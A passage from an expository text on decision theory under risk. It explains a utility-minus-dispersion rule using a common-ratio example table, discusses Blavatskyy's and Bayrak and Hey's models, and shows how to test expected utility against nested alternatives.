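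- If the improved outcome is below U, its own shortfall also shrinks. The net change in r is qpδ − pδ, so V changes by pδ(1 + ρ(1 − q)).

Neither change can be negative when ρ is between −1 and 1, so a better payoff never makes the lottery worse.

The rule can still violate the independence axiom. With u(x) = x and ρ = 0.5, the four lotteries of the common-ratio example have these values:

| Lottery | U | r | V |
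|---|---|---|---|
| £3 for certain | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 80% chance of £4 | 3.20 | 0.64 | 2.88 |
| 25% chance of £3 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.469 |
| 20% chance of £4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.480 |

The person takes the certain £3 and then the 20% chance of £4, as many people do. Any ρ between about 0.31 and 0.65 gives this pattern. Multiplying both prizes by 1,000 multiplies every value by 1,000, so the pattern is the same at £3,000 and £4,000. The linear standardised form needed a much larger weight on skewness at those prizes.

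Blavatskyy (2014), in *A Theory of Decision-Making Under Risk as a Tradeoff between Expected Utility*, adds a second parameter, for the skewness of utility. The first parameter allows for disappointment when an outcome's utility is below the lottery's expected utility, and elation when it is above. The second allows for a taste for gambling. The theory accounts for the Allais paradox, the common-ratio effect, and choices that contradict rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory. In some problems, it can also produce the reverse of the common-ratio effect. This flexibility helps the theory fit varied data, but it also makes either pattern weak evidence for the theory unless the parameters are known in advance.

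In 2020, Oben Bayrak and John Hey proposed a related model that takes account of both dispersion and skewness, and compared it with six other models of choice under risk. It fitted better than many of its rivals and predicted new choices reasonably well. Neither result distinguishes models based on moments of money from models based on moments of utility in general, because the study compared only seven particular formulas.

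### Testing expected utility inside a larger theory

Theories that include expected utility as a special case allow a more direct test. An analyst can fit V = U − ρr once with ρ free and once with ρ fixed at zero. If expected utility is correct and the sample is large, twice the difference in ln L will exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value above 3.84 is evidence that ρ is not zero. With two extra parameters, as in Blavatskyy's theory, the threshold is 5.99. This tests whether adding dispersion to expected utility improves the fit, whereas comparing power utility with a three-moment rule can show only that one formula fits better than the other, and both may be wrong.

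The analyst still has to specify u, and misspecifying it can produce a false result. If the true utility function is S-shaped and the analyst fits a power function, a non-zero ρ may improve the fit by compensating for the missing inflection point. Estimating a separate utility for each payoff avoids this problem, provided the experiment uses the same few payoffs in many lotteries.

The odds must also vary across lotteries. Suppose every lottery offers an even chance of a prize or nothing. A person with u(x) = x and ρ = 0.5 values an even chance of £20 at 10 − 0.5 × 5 = £7.50. An expected-utility maximiser with u(x) = x^0.707 also values it at £7.50, and the two agree for every size of prize. The analyst therefore cannot estimate ρ and the exponent separately from such choices, however many there are. Their choices can differ at other odds. Both people prefer £3 for certain to an 80% chance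 of £4, which the person with ρ = 0.5 values at £2.88 and the expected-utility maximiser at about £2.92. If both chances of winning are divided by four, the person with ρ = 0.5 prefers the 20% chance of £4 to the 25% chance of £3, while the expected-utility maximiser prefers the 25% chance of £3.
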